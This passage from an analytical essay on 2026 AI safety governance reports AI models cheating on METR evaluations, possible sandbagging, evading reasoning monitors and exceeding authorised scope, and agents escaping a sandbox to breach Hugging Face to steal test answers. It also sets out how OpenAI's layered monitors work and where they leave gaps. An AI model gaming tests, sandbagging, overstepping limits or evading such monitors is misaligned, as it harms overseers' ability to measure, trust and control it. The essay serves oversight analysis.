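where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours, h is the time horizon, and k is how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the right-hand side is 1 and p is 50%. With k = 1 and a horizon of 10 hours, the model would succeed on 80% of 2.5-hour tasks and 20% of 40-hour tasks.

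Real results are less smooth. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. It succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks lasting 90 minutes to 3 hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The tasks are self-contained and software can score them, which makes them cleaner than most real work. The human testers don't know the project beforehand, so METR compares their times to those of a new hire or a freelance contractor. A time horizon is therefore a reasonable basis for a threshold on automated software work, but a poor one for a threshold on biological weapons.

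### One set of runs, three results

METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had evaluated with its usual agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

METR (2026) published an estimate for each way of treating these runs. The last two columns of the table show the result of applying a hypothetical gate at 40 hours, about one working week, first using the estimate alone and then using the interval rule from the previous section.

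| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval | Gate using the estimate | Gate using the interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours | Continue | Borderline, as the upper end is at the limit |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours | Block | Human review |
| Success | Over 270 hours | None given | Block | Human review, as there is no interval |

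METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement of the model's capabilities.

The model and its runs are the same in every row, so the scoring rule alone determines whether the gate lets the work continue. Setting the rule before the run would keep staff from choosing the verdict, but the developer would still have to decide which rule to use.

METR's standard rule credits the model only for what it did without cheating. This probably understates ability, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. The rule also has a perverse effect in a gate, because a model that cheats more gets a lower measured horizon and passes more easily.

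Counting cheating as success has the opposite fault, because it credits the model with solving a 20-hour problem when finding the answer may have been an hour's work. Those runs still matter to a developer worried about hacking, since finding flaws in a test environment is a relevant skill, but the human time for the original task doesn't measure that skill.

Discarding the runs can skew the estimate because the model cheated more on some tasks than others. It left METR with no data on several long tasks, and Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that these were some of the most informative ones. The estimate then depends heavily on shorter tasks.

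A gate could use the first and last rows as bounds. If every cheating run had been an honest attempt, each would have succeeded or failed, and the estimate would have fallen between 11.3 hours and the figure above 270 hours. A 40-hour limit lies inside that range, so the right response is to hold the work and repair the test. METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so testers could fix the bugs, clarify the instructions and rerun the affected tasks.

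It would also make sense to set a separate limit on the cheating rate, above which the test counts as invalid and the gate fails closed. Checking for cheating would be slow. METR says a time-horizon evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, partly because several people review runs that software or staff flagged for cheating. Any cheating they miss is counted as success.

In June, METR settled the question by judgment, using other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly more capable than the best existing models on software and research tasks, and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement.

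That conclusion is plausible. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, compared with 88.0 for its previous model (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*). But in its system card, the safety document it publishes with a model, OpenAI also acknowledges cases of the model cheating on tasks and inventing research results. Scores from other benchmarks are good evidence only if somebody checked those runs for cheating too.

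OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's post. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information.

### Where the task suite gives out

Even if the model had not cheated, METR could not have measured a 71-hour horizon properly. Its website warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the suite it used.

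To locate the point where a model succeeds half the time, testers need tasks it usually fails as well as tasks it usually completes. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. METR's estimate of 12 hours had an interval from 5 to 66 hours.

A simplified calculation shows how sensitive the result can be. Suppose a model succeeds on 90% of one-hour tasks, and the curve is drawn through that point and its success rate on five 16-hour tasks. The horizon is about 10 hours if the model completes two of the five, about 30 hours if it completes three, and about 1,800 hours if it completes four. METR fits its curve to all the tasks, so its estimates change less than this, but reviewers' decisions about cheating on a handful of long tasks can still change them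 greatly.

The suite became outdated quickly. METR (2026) released it in January as Time Horizon 1.1, with new estimates for 14 models, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called it nearly saturated. Longer tasks are expensive to prepare because people have to do them. One person would need nearly seven working weeks to complete a 270-hour task, and METR would want several successful attempts.

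In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which gives results for public models on work relevant to AI research. The update added open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in METR's original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

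On these figures, GPT-6 Astra would be at about the limit of the hypothetical 40-hour gate. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows by a factor of about 3.2 in six months, so a developer that tested twice a year would need an alarm at about 12.6 hours, or lower to allow for error or weak elicitation. Even the lowest of the three readings for GPT-5.6 Sol is only just below 12.6 hours.

The doubling time seems to be more reliable than the horizon of any one model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical spread between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. That could turn a reading of 71 hours into 31, which is below the 40-hour limit.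 Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28–47%.

How hard it is to lengthen a model's time horizon also depends on its current horizon. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes a human. Difficulty hardly changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rose almost steadily. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A developer that estimated its growth rate from horizons below 30 minutes would set the wrong alarm level for longer ones.

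The open-ended tasks in the November update have a different weakness. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. This is good evidence that the models were still poor at such work, but it is hard to base a gate on, because a score of zero doesn't show how fast models are improving or how close one is to its first success.

### Models that recognise a test

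Test awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model can recognise a test and still perform as well as it can, so test awareness is different from sandbagging. But sandbagging only on tests requires a model to tell them from real use, so greater test awareness makes selective sandbagging easier.

A model that exploits bugs to pass a test is trying to score well, so GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating isn't a sign of sandbagging on those tasks. But METR observed that the model had substantial awareness of its situation, including reasoning about the test environment.

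A model's awareness that it is being tested can rise during training. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that the measured rate of awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% over an OpenAI RL run. This is a problem for checkpoint tests, which compare a model with its earlier versions. In an extreme case, a model might deliberately fail whenever it recognises a test. If its true success rate rose from 45% to 50% over such a run, its measured score would fall from 44% to 40%, and the developer would conclude that the model was getting slightly worse. The final gap of 10 points between the true and measured rates would exceed the 8 points that the worked example in the previous section allowed for weak elicitation. The reported figures don't show that the model in the OpenAI run behaved this way.

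The problem has continued in 2026. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, published in November, states that the model showed more signs of test awareness than GPT-6 Astra, as the blogger thezvi notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. He adds that GPT-6 Astra was already highly aware of being tested, sometimes without writing it down. He thinks it safe to assume that later Astra models will always recognise a test unless OpenAI changes course, which is an extrapolation. Unwritten awareness already matters, because a count based on a model's written reasoning would miss it.

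Scores are also hard to interpret when they go down. The GPT-6.2 models did slightly worse on some high-level biology tests, and thezvi worried about sandbagging. A small drop could equally be due to chance or a side effect of training for other skills, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

### Finding or allowing for hidden ability

Stronger elicitation is the most direct response. Before a full evaluation, METR tries the model on a small set of practice tasks, chooses the agent software that suits it and fixes failures unrelated to ability. The choice of software can matter. GPT-5.6 Sol's Terminal-Bench score rose from 88.8 to 91.9 in a mode that splits the work among several subagents. Stronger elicitation corrects for a poor set-up, but better prompts and tools may do little with a model that is deliberately underperforming.

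Further training may do more to bring out hidden abilities. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues had one team train five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and had a second team try to identify them. The second team could not reliably do so from the models' answers or their internal activity. Prompting did not reliably bring out the hidden ability. Training on even a single correct demonstration of the task consistently did, but it sometimes raised the scores of honest models too.

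This makes the method a poor way to show that a model is sandbagging, but it is much more useful for a gate, which depends on how well the model can perform, whatever the reason for its earlier score. The main doubt is whether the result carries over, because the researchers had trained their models to underperform, and a model that came to do so during ordinary training might be harder to correct. Someone also has to produce the correct demonstration, which takes weeks for the longest tasks.

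A developer can instead treat a model as over a threshold whenever it cannot rule that out, as OpenAI has done. This protects against some sandbagging without requiring anyone to detect it, but it only works if the tests can still show that some models are below the threshold. With the cheating runs discarded, the upper end of METR's interval for GPT-5.6 Sol is 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. No sensible limit would be higher than that, so if a gate required the whole interval to be below the limit, no model this capable could pass until someone built a better test suite. A developer may be able to accept that if the consequence is extra safeguards, but if it is a halt, staff will be under heavy pressure to override the gate.

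Testers can also look for signs of deliberate underperformance. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it used AI to review the model's reasoning. The review helped METR judge that strategic underperformance was unlikely, and it uncovered many cases of cheating. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", which made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. This evidence depends on the developer answering accurately and the model's reasoning being readable. OpenAI's November system card reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests.

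METR took some comfort from how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, since a company that catches and reports cheating would probably catch worse behaviour too. A future model with far fewer such problems would worry METR more, because it might have learned to avoid detection. METR argues that pre-release tests can't settle whether this has happened, and that outside evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to find out.

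## GPT-6 Astra and OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold

METR could not measure GPT-5.6 Sol reliably but still judged it to be below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. In August 2026, OpenAI was similarly unsure about the hacking ability of its next model, Astra, and could not conclude that it was below the Critical threshold for cyber. OpenAI slowed work on the model, designated it Critical on 1 September and began releasing it two days later as GPT-6 Astra. The slowdown may be the first public example of a leading AI company holding back a model because of cyber concerns, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

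### The two levels and the halt rule

OpenAI wrote its Preparedness Framework to prevent "severe harm", by which it means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The framework sets High and Critical thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. These are the ones for cybersecurity:

| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI must do |
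|---|---|---|
| High | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice | Secure the model to a High standard; add safeguards against misuse before external release, and against misaligned behaviour before large-scale internal use |
| Critical | Find unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems and build working exploits for them, without human intervention; or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets, given only a broad goal | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard |

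A High model makes familiar kinds of attack easier and more common, while a Critical model creates a threat with no precedent. OpenAI says a Critical model might attack, for example, military systems, industrial systems or OpenAI's own infrastructure. The risk to OpenAI's infrastructure explains why the halt rule covers development, since a model that can break into well-defended systems may also be able to break out of the systems it is being trained in.

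The framework has no safeguards or security standard for the Critical level. Its appendix lists example safeguards and required security practices only for the High level, so the halt rule partly requires OpenAI to write the missing standard before going further.

### From "cannot rule out" to release

On 6 August, after several days of internal evaluations and advice from experts, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It set stricter controls for the model, including isolated test environments, limits on network and tool access, and stronger protection for the weights. It paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet those controls.

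Other restrictions that summer had a different origin, a July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI then stopped running its frontier models in research clusters for any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code and then reviewed the jobs one by one. On 18 August, it disclosed that it had also paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and that its largest planned RL run was still on hold.

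OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) links the two-week pause to the Hugging Face incident. The pause seems to have been mainly a response to something OpenAI's agents had already done, although it looks like what the halt rule calls for. OpenAI gave no start date in either post, so it is unclear whether the pause began before or after the company's finding about Astra.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's decision or announcement | Work on hold | Work under way |
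|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Astra may be Critical | Astra work that does not meet the new controls | Astra work that meets them |
| 18 August | Disclosure of the two-week RL pause | The largest planned RL run; a "significant number" of Astra jobs | Smaller-scale training and evaluations |
| 28 August | Restart of the large RL run | Some smaller experimental runs | The large run, under new requirements |
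| 1 September | Astra is Critical, and its safeguards are sufficient for release | Some smaller experimental runs | Preparation for release |

OpenAI based the designation on benchmarks and expert-led tests. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can develop exploits from known flaws. Because the model might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a second set from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this set than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test.

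With only twenty tasks, a score of 50% would have a margin of error of about 20 points either way. The two new flaws are better evidence of capability than any score, because finding and exploiting an unknown flaw even once shows that a model can do it. In the expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and combined them into working attacks.

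These examples don't cover the whole definition, which refers to "many" systems and to flaws of every severity, so people had to use their judgment to conclude that the evidence was enough. If they were wrong, they put unnecessary safeguards on a model, which is much less dangerous than leaving out necessary ones.

### How much of the work stopped

Read literally, the halt rule required OpenAI to stop all development of Astra, but OpenAI stopped only part of it. One possible explanation is that the rule had not yet taken effect, because "cannot rule out" is weaker than a finding that the model is Critical. OpenAI made that finding on 1 September, in the same post where it judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release, so on this reading the rule never halted any work on Astra.

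Alternatively, OpenAI may have met the rule's condition in August by specifying stricter controls, in which case the halt would have ended almost immediately. OpenAI did not say in its posts which reading is correct.

In practice, OpenAI's response was closer to the one reported in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), which was to slow development until the company had the right safeguards in place. This was less than a halt, but the condition for resuming was stricter than the framework's, because a paused job had to comply with the new controls, whereas the framework requires only that OpenAI specify them.

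The timing is harder to defend. OpenAI attributes the change in its assessment between 7 August and 1 September to more evidence and further evaluations. Astra may therefore have already passed the threshold by 7 August. If so, some work on a Critical model continued for at least 25 days before OpenAI designated it Critical. The large RL run for future versions of Astra restarted four days before the designation.

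#### Who decided, and on what evidence

In its posts of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September, OpenAI did not name the people who made these decisions. Under its framework, the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates makes the final decision. The company's leadership also appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms and can decide without the group. A board committee can review decisions and require reports, and the board itself can reverse a decision. The framework gives no other body the power to overrule the chief executive, and the board can do so only if it learns of a problem.

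There is little public evidence to justify restarting the large run. In mid-August, OpenAI said it was using smaller-scale training and evaluations to study the model's behaviour, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. On 1 September, it reported that it had restarted the run once new safety and security requirements were in place. It did not publish a score the model had to reach or a test the safeguards had to pass.

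OpenAI did publish results for Astra itself. In one test, it gave models the hardest tasks from the evaluation involved in the July break-in, along with tempting opportunities to attack the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to reach those systems in 56% of the tests that simulated the benchmark, and Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but a model may hold back only because it detects that it is being tested.

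OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges this difficulty. Six days after the release, the company amended the card to explain that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in all settings. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra could underperform on evaluations undetected when testers pushed it to evade the monitors.

The evidence that Astra was highly capable is therefore stronger than the evidence that it was safe to keep training. The capability finding, which OpenAI needed to justify slowing down, is solid because a model can't fake a working exploit. To justify continuing, OpenAI needed evidence that Astra behaved safely, which is weaker because a model can behave well when it suspects it is being tested.

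#### Whether any step was automatic

As far as OpenAI's accounts show, no test score automatically stopped any work on Astra. When a model exceeds a score limit in the framework's automated evaluations, the result goes into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, which can conclude that the model has crossed the capability threshold or ask for more research. With Astra, people also interpreted the results, chose which jobs to pause and decided when to restart them.

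According to the system card, the monitoring covered all use of Astra with tools. It automatically paged staff, who could then stop a job "as appropriate". OpenAI also introduced "blocking" alignment evaluations for Astra models, followed by a period of restricted use, before its staff could use them widely as coding agents. These evaluations act as a gate on internal use but not on training.

### Safeguards on paper

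The wording of the halt rule has two weaknesses. It requires OpenAI to specify safeguards but not to show that they work, and it takes effect only when a model reaches the threshold.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes what a better rule would contain. It scores twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. In its model, each measure of risk is paired with a measure of how well the developer's controls work. If the risk reaches a set level, the controls must reach a matching level, and the developer pauses if they can't. The limits include a safety margin because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly. The developer also keeps checking that the controls work.

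By that standard, specifying a control is only the first step. OpenAI could satisfy its halt rule with a document describing controls it had not yet built or tested. That rule is weaker than even the usual commitment, which METR describes as a promise to halt if a dangerous capability emerges before the developer can put the right mitigations "in place".

OpenAI restarted its large run in August because new requirements were in place, but a model in one of its training runs still reached the internet the next month. Stelling and colleagues want developers to verify that their controls work, because a control can fail even when it is in place.

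The threshold also lacked a margin. An alarm level well below it would have started the response while Astra, or an earlier checkpoint, was still clearly less capable. Instead, OpenAI said its evaluations over the previous few days had revealed "significant advancements", which suggests that it had little warning.

Other parts of the framework answer some of this criticism. OpenAI promises to start work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, and to add safeguards during development when it forecasts that a model will become Critical. It also promises that the safeguards on a Critical model will "sufficiently minimize" the risks during development, which is a much stronger requirement than specifying safeguards. But the early-warning provisions call for safeguards, not a halt. The procedure for judging whether safeguards are sufficient ends in a recommendation about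 a proposed deployment, so it doesn't fit a decision about whether to continue a training run.

Low scores were common among the frameworks in the review. The median was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. A framework that combined the best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, and that companies tend to promise to develop mitigations instead of specifying them in advance. They accept that this discretion may be practical when the science is uncertain. They also warn that a company's documents may not reflect its practice. In Astra's case, OpenAI's practice was in one respect stricter than its rule.

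### Precaution without a new framework

OpenAI presents its response as precautionary and compares it with June 2025, when its models were approaching the High threshold for biology and it strengthened safeguards, expanded testing and brought in outside experts. With Astra, too, it acted before it was certain that the model was Critical. The stricter security requirements caused what OpenAI called "great cost and delays to frontier research". Waiting for proof would have avoided some of the delay, but OpenAI would have continued to run a possibly Critical model under its old controls.

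In version 2 of its framework, from April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached a Critical level. Astra reached that level while version 2 was still in force, and no newer version had been published by mid-November 2026.

OpenAI has been revising its safety rules since at least August, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how it meets Californian and European rules, but it says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation. In November, Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* still described the Preparedness Framework as the basis of OpenAI's testing.

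Some of the likely contents are public. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. OpenAI was working on a framework to codify this practice, though it called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". Requiring safety cases would help with the weakness in the halt rule, because a safety case has to include evidence that the safeguards work. By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, so its involvement is still optional.

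OpenAI still uses the Critical level. On 5 November, it released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers and rated it Critical, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, was rated High. OpenAI reported that the new model had helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and that 588 of those flaws were previously unknown. OpenAI has described Astra's safeguards in posts and a system card, but its framework has no standard for the Critical level, so outsiders have no fixed list to check the next Critical model against.

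### A release stopped over alignment

In late September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because of the model's behaviour in tests. The company did not cite a capability threshold.

GPT-6.1 Astra showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). The model also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". It also fell short in how it told users about its work.

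NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the model was less prone to "model laziness", which includes giving up when a task becomes hard. It also reports that the model tried to use external tools even when doing so could create safety risks. The improvement and the failures may be connected, since a model that keeps trying will meet more restrictions and have more chances to work around them.

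A capability gate could easily have missed this problem. GPT-6.1 Astra could have been no better at hacking than GPT-6 Astra and still more dangerous to release, because it was less likely to stay within its instructions. Alignment plays an indirect role in the Preparedness Framework, where one way to argue that a highly capable model is safe is to show that it follows instructions and gives very few signs of deception. These test results would undermine that argument.

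OpenAI released a model two days after finding that it had crossed the company's highest capability threshold, and withheld the next one because of how it behaved. The two decisions are consistent if the first model's safeguards were sufficient, since the framework allows very capable models to be released with sufficient safeguards. Release decisions now also depend heavily on the alignment tests, which are easier for a model to game than the hacking tests.

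The decision stopped the release, but OpenAI planned to keep the underlying model and give it more RL training for later GPT-6 versions, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. Jain's published remarks include no score or pass mark, so they don't show how far the model fell short or what a successor would have to achieve.

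## OpenAI's live monitoring of reinforcement learning runs

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it behaved in tests. The company also monitors its models during training so that staff can intervene before a run ends. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes a four-layer monitoring system that uses little compute on most activity and much more on the small part that looks suspicious.

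### One transcript, four layers

Suppose an agent is taking a cybersecurity evaluation in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no internet access. Its task is to attack a practice program, but partway through it starts sending unusual requests to an internal server that supplies software packages. The transcript contains the agent's written reasoning, its tool calls and their results.

Layer 0 consists of activation probes. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, describe the baseline way to build one. The developer starts with labelled examples of concerning and harmless behaviour, records the model's activations for each at one layer of its network, and fits a logistic regression to tell the two groups apart. If x is the list of activations, the probe computes

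score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·x + b)))

where w·x multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. The fitting process sets the weights w and the constant b. The score lies between 0 and 1, and the probe raises a flag when it passes a chosen cut-off. This takes very little arithmetic compared with producing the token, so a probe can run all the time. Tillman and Mossing, both at OpenAI, also describe a costlier version in which the model first receives a description of what to look for.

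Some evidence from outside OpenAI suggests that probes can detect relevant behaviour. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, or getting a high score without doing the intended task. Goodfire, which sells tools for examining AI models, built probes that detect this signal in real time.

If a probe flags the agent's odd requests, a reviewing model (layer 1) checks the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate the evaluation. Diario TI reports that the reviewer gets the same context the agent had when it acted, so it can take into account the information the agent had about its instructions.

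If the reviewer suspects an escape attempt, an investigating agent (layer 2) checks what the evaluation was for and reconstructs the sequence of events. It can read the monitored agent's earlier context windows (the limited text a model works with at one time) and write and run code in its own isolated environment to examine the evidence. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI uses separate investigators for security and alignment. This transcript would go to the security investigator, which looks for incidents that may need someone to step in, rather than to the alignment investigator, which looks for behaviour worth studying.

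For sensitive workloads, layer 3 compares the transcript with network logs and other machine records before deciding whether to alert a person. In this case, the logs could show whether the agent's requests reached the internet. They are also harder for the agent to misrepresent than its own account of its work. But the system is a cascade, so an agent whose transcript looks harmless to the earlier layers may never reach layer 3.

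### Which work the system covers

Transcripts from frontier RL runs and internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, skip the activation probes and go straight to the reviewer. NDTV Profit attributes this to "the sensitivity of the probes", which could mean that they raise too many false alarms on this work or that they miss too much. Without the probes, the reviewer has to read all of it instead of a selection, which takes more work but means that nothing is missed because the probes failed to flag it. When OpenAI described the system in August, it put the probes first and mentioned no exceptions, so these may have been added later.

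The reviewer checks these workloads at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to make room in its context window. OpenAI also plans to allow no more than 30 minutes between checks, which is sensible because an agent can take many actions in a single turn.

Before the July incident, OpenAI had focused its monitoring on internal use of its frontier models and on frontier RL runs, which it considered the riskiest work. For models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, it now monitors every RL run, every evaluation and every environment with tools, according to Diario TI. It also monitors all internal Codex traffic and most work with models it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. By 18 November, OpenAI had extended monitoring to all internal deployments that use tools, and its frontier training no longer had live internet access.

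### The random 5%

Where the probes do run, OpenAI sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity they did not flag. This barely improves detection. If the probes flag 95% of the transcripts that contain real misbehaviour (a recall of 95%) and the reviewer recognises every case it sees, the random sample would catch 5% of the remaining 5%, or 0.25%, raising recall to 95.25%.

The sample also adds a lot of work for what it catches. If the probes flag 10% of all activity, adding 5% of the other 90% raises the reviewer's workload to 14.5% of all activity. This is 45% more work, and it raises the detection rate by only a quarter of a percentage point.

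Reviewing a sample of the unflagged activity is mainly useful for estimating what the probes miss. OpenAI is still assessing whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment, and it can't tell from the flagged activity alone. Each miss found in a 5% sample represents about 20 in all the unflagged activity. If the probes correctly flag 950 transcripts and the reviewer finds three misses in the sample, the probes missed an estimated 60 transcripts, and their estimated recall is 950/1,010, or about 94%.

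Three cases are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% interval runs from about 12 misses to 175, so recall could be as high as 99% or as low as 84%. With ten times as much data and 30 misses in the sample, the range would narrow to about 92–96%.

Even a large sample counts only the misses that the reviewer can recognise. If a new form of deception fools both the probes and the reviewer, the estimated recall will be too high. The sample also provides no information about frontier RL runs, where the reviewer already sees everything and any misses are the reviewer's own. OpenAI's list of other checks includes audits of internal traffic and red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat the system. Either could help to find those misses.

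### From an alert to a pause

Under the rule OpenAI set in August, teams paged by the system are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. By October, the highest-priority alerts went to the security and training teams, according to Diario TI.

The rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. This is a sensible default for a possible escape, but staff have to follow it under pressure, when a pause may interrupt expensive work.

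The permitted delays also add up. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging a concern. If the checks are 30 minutes apart and staff take their full 30 minutes, an agent could have 90 minutes before anyone decides to pause it. Stopping the job takes more time, which OpenAI has since tried to shorten with Control Room. A 90-minute response could interrupt an attack that takes many hours, but it would be far too slow to stop an agent from copying a password.

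In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring would add roughly 20% to the inference compute being monitored. This overhead varies substantially between workloads, partly because the layered system can review a larger share of some workloads than others. If a review used 30% as much compute as the work it covered, reviewing everything would add 30%, while reviewing the 14.5% in the earlier example would add only about 4%. The 20% estimate is older than the October description of the system, so the current figure may be different.

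### The Hugging Face incident and its replay

The July incident began in a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym. The agents ran on IM1, a research model that OpenAI used only internally. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had left off the usual safety guardrails because it assumed the sandbox would contain the models.

The agents found a previously unknown flaw in an internal service for downloading approved software. They moved through OpenAI's network until they reached the internet, and coordinated through an improvised message board. They then used stolen credentials and other flaws to get into Hugging Face, as Fortune (2026) reported. They were apparently trying to cheat, and The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that they accessed test solutions in Hugging Face's database.

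Besides stealing an answer sheet, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Much of this took 13 hours or less. The agents also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI. OpenAI says the incident did not affect customer data.

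In October, OpenAI replayed the recorded activity with its current monitors switched on. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left the sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Even if staff had taken 30 minutes to decide, they would have had more than 29 hours to stop the agents.

Despite the impressive margin, the replay is a weak test of how the system would handle something new. OpenAI ran it on a known incident more than two months after publishing a technical report on it, so the people improving the monitors could study the behaviour they needed to catch. Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent validation. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, found several new vulnerabilities when they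 reviewed the system as it stood on or before 21 July, and that they have not verified OpenAI's fixes.

A better test would use misbehaviour that the monitors' designers had not seen. OpenAI has started to elicit such misbehaviour with auditing agents, which change a model's tasks and environment, watch how it responds and adapt their next attempt. The agents have found models using other people's credentials and trying to cross sandbox boundaries to recover lost data. OpenAI says that eliciting these failures also lets it test whether its safeguards would detect and contain them.

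The replay also leaves out the human response, which had failed before July. In late May, an internal team noticed that models under test were reaching the open internet. On 27 June, a cybersecurity tool raised an alert that staff traced to agents moving through the network with the help of the message board. The on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have led it to respond earlier.

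An earlier alert would not have helped if staff had reached the same conclusion they did in June. The August rule addresses this by requiring staff to prove that an alert is false. They could hardly have done so on 27 June, because the activity was real. But they might still have argued that it did not violate a critical boundary, so the rule's effectiveness depends on how the system and its operators classify an alert.

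### The September incident

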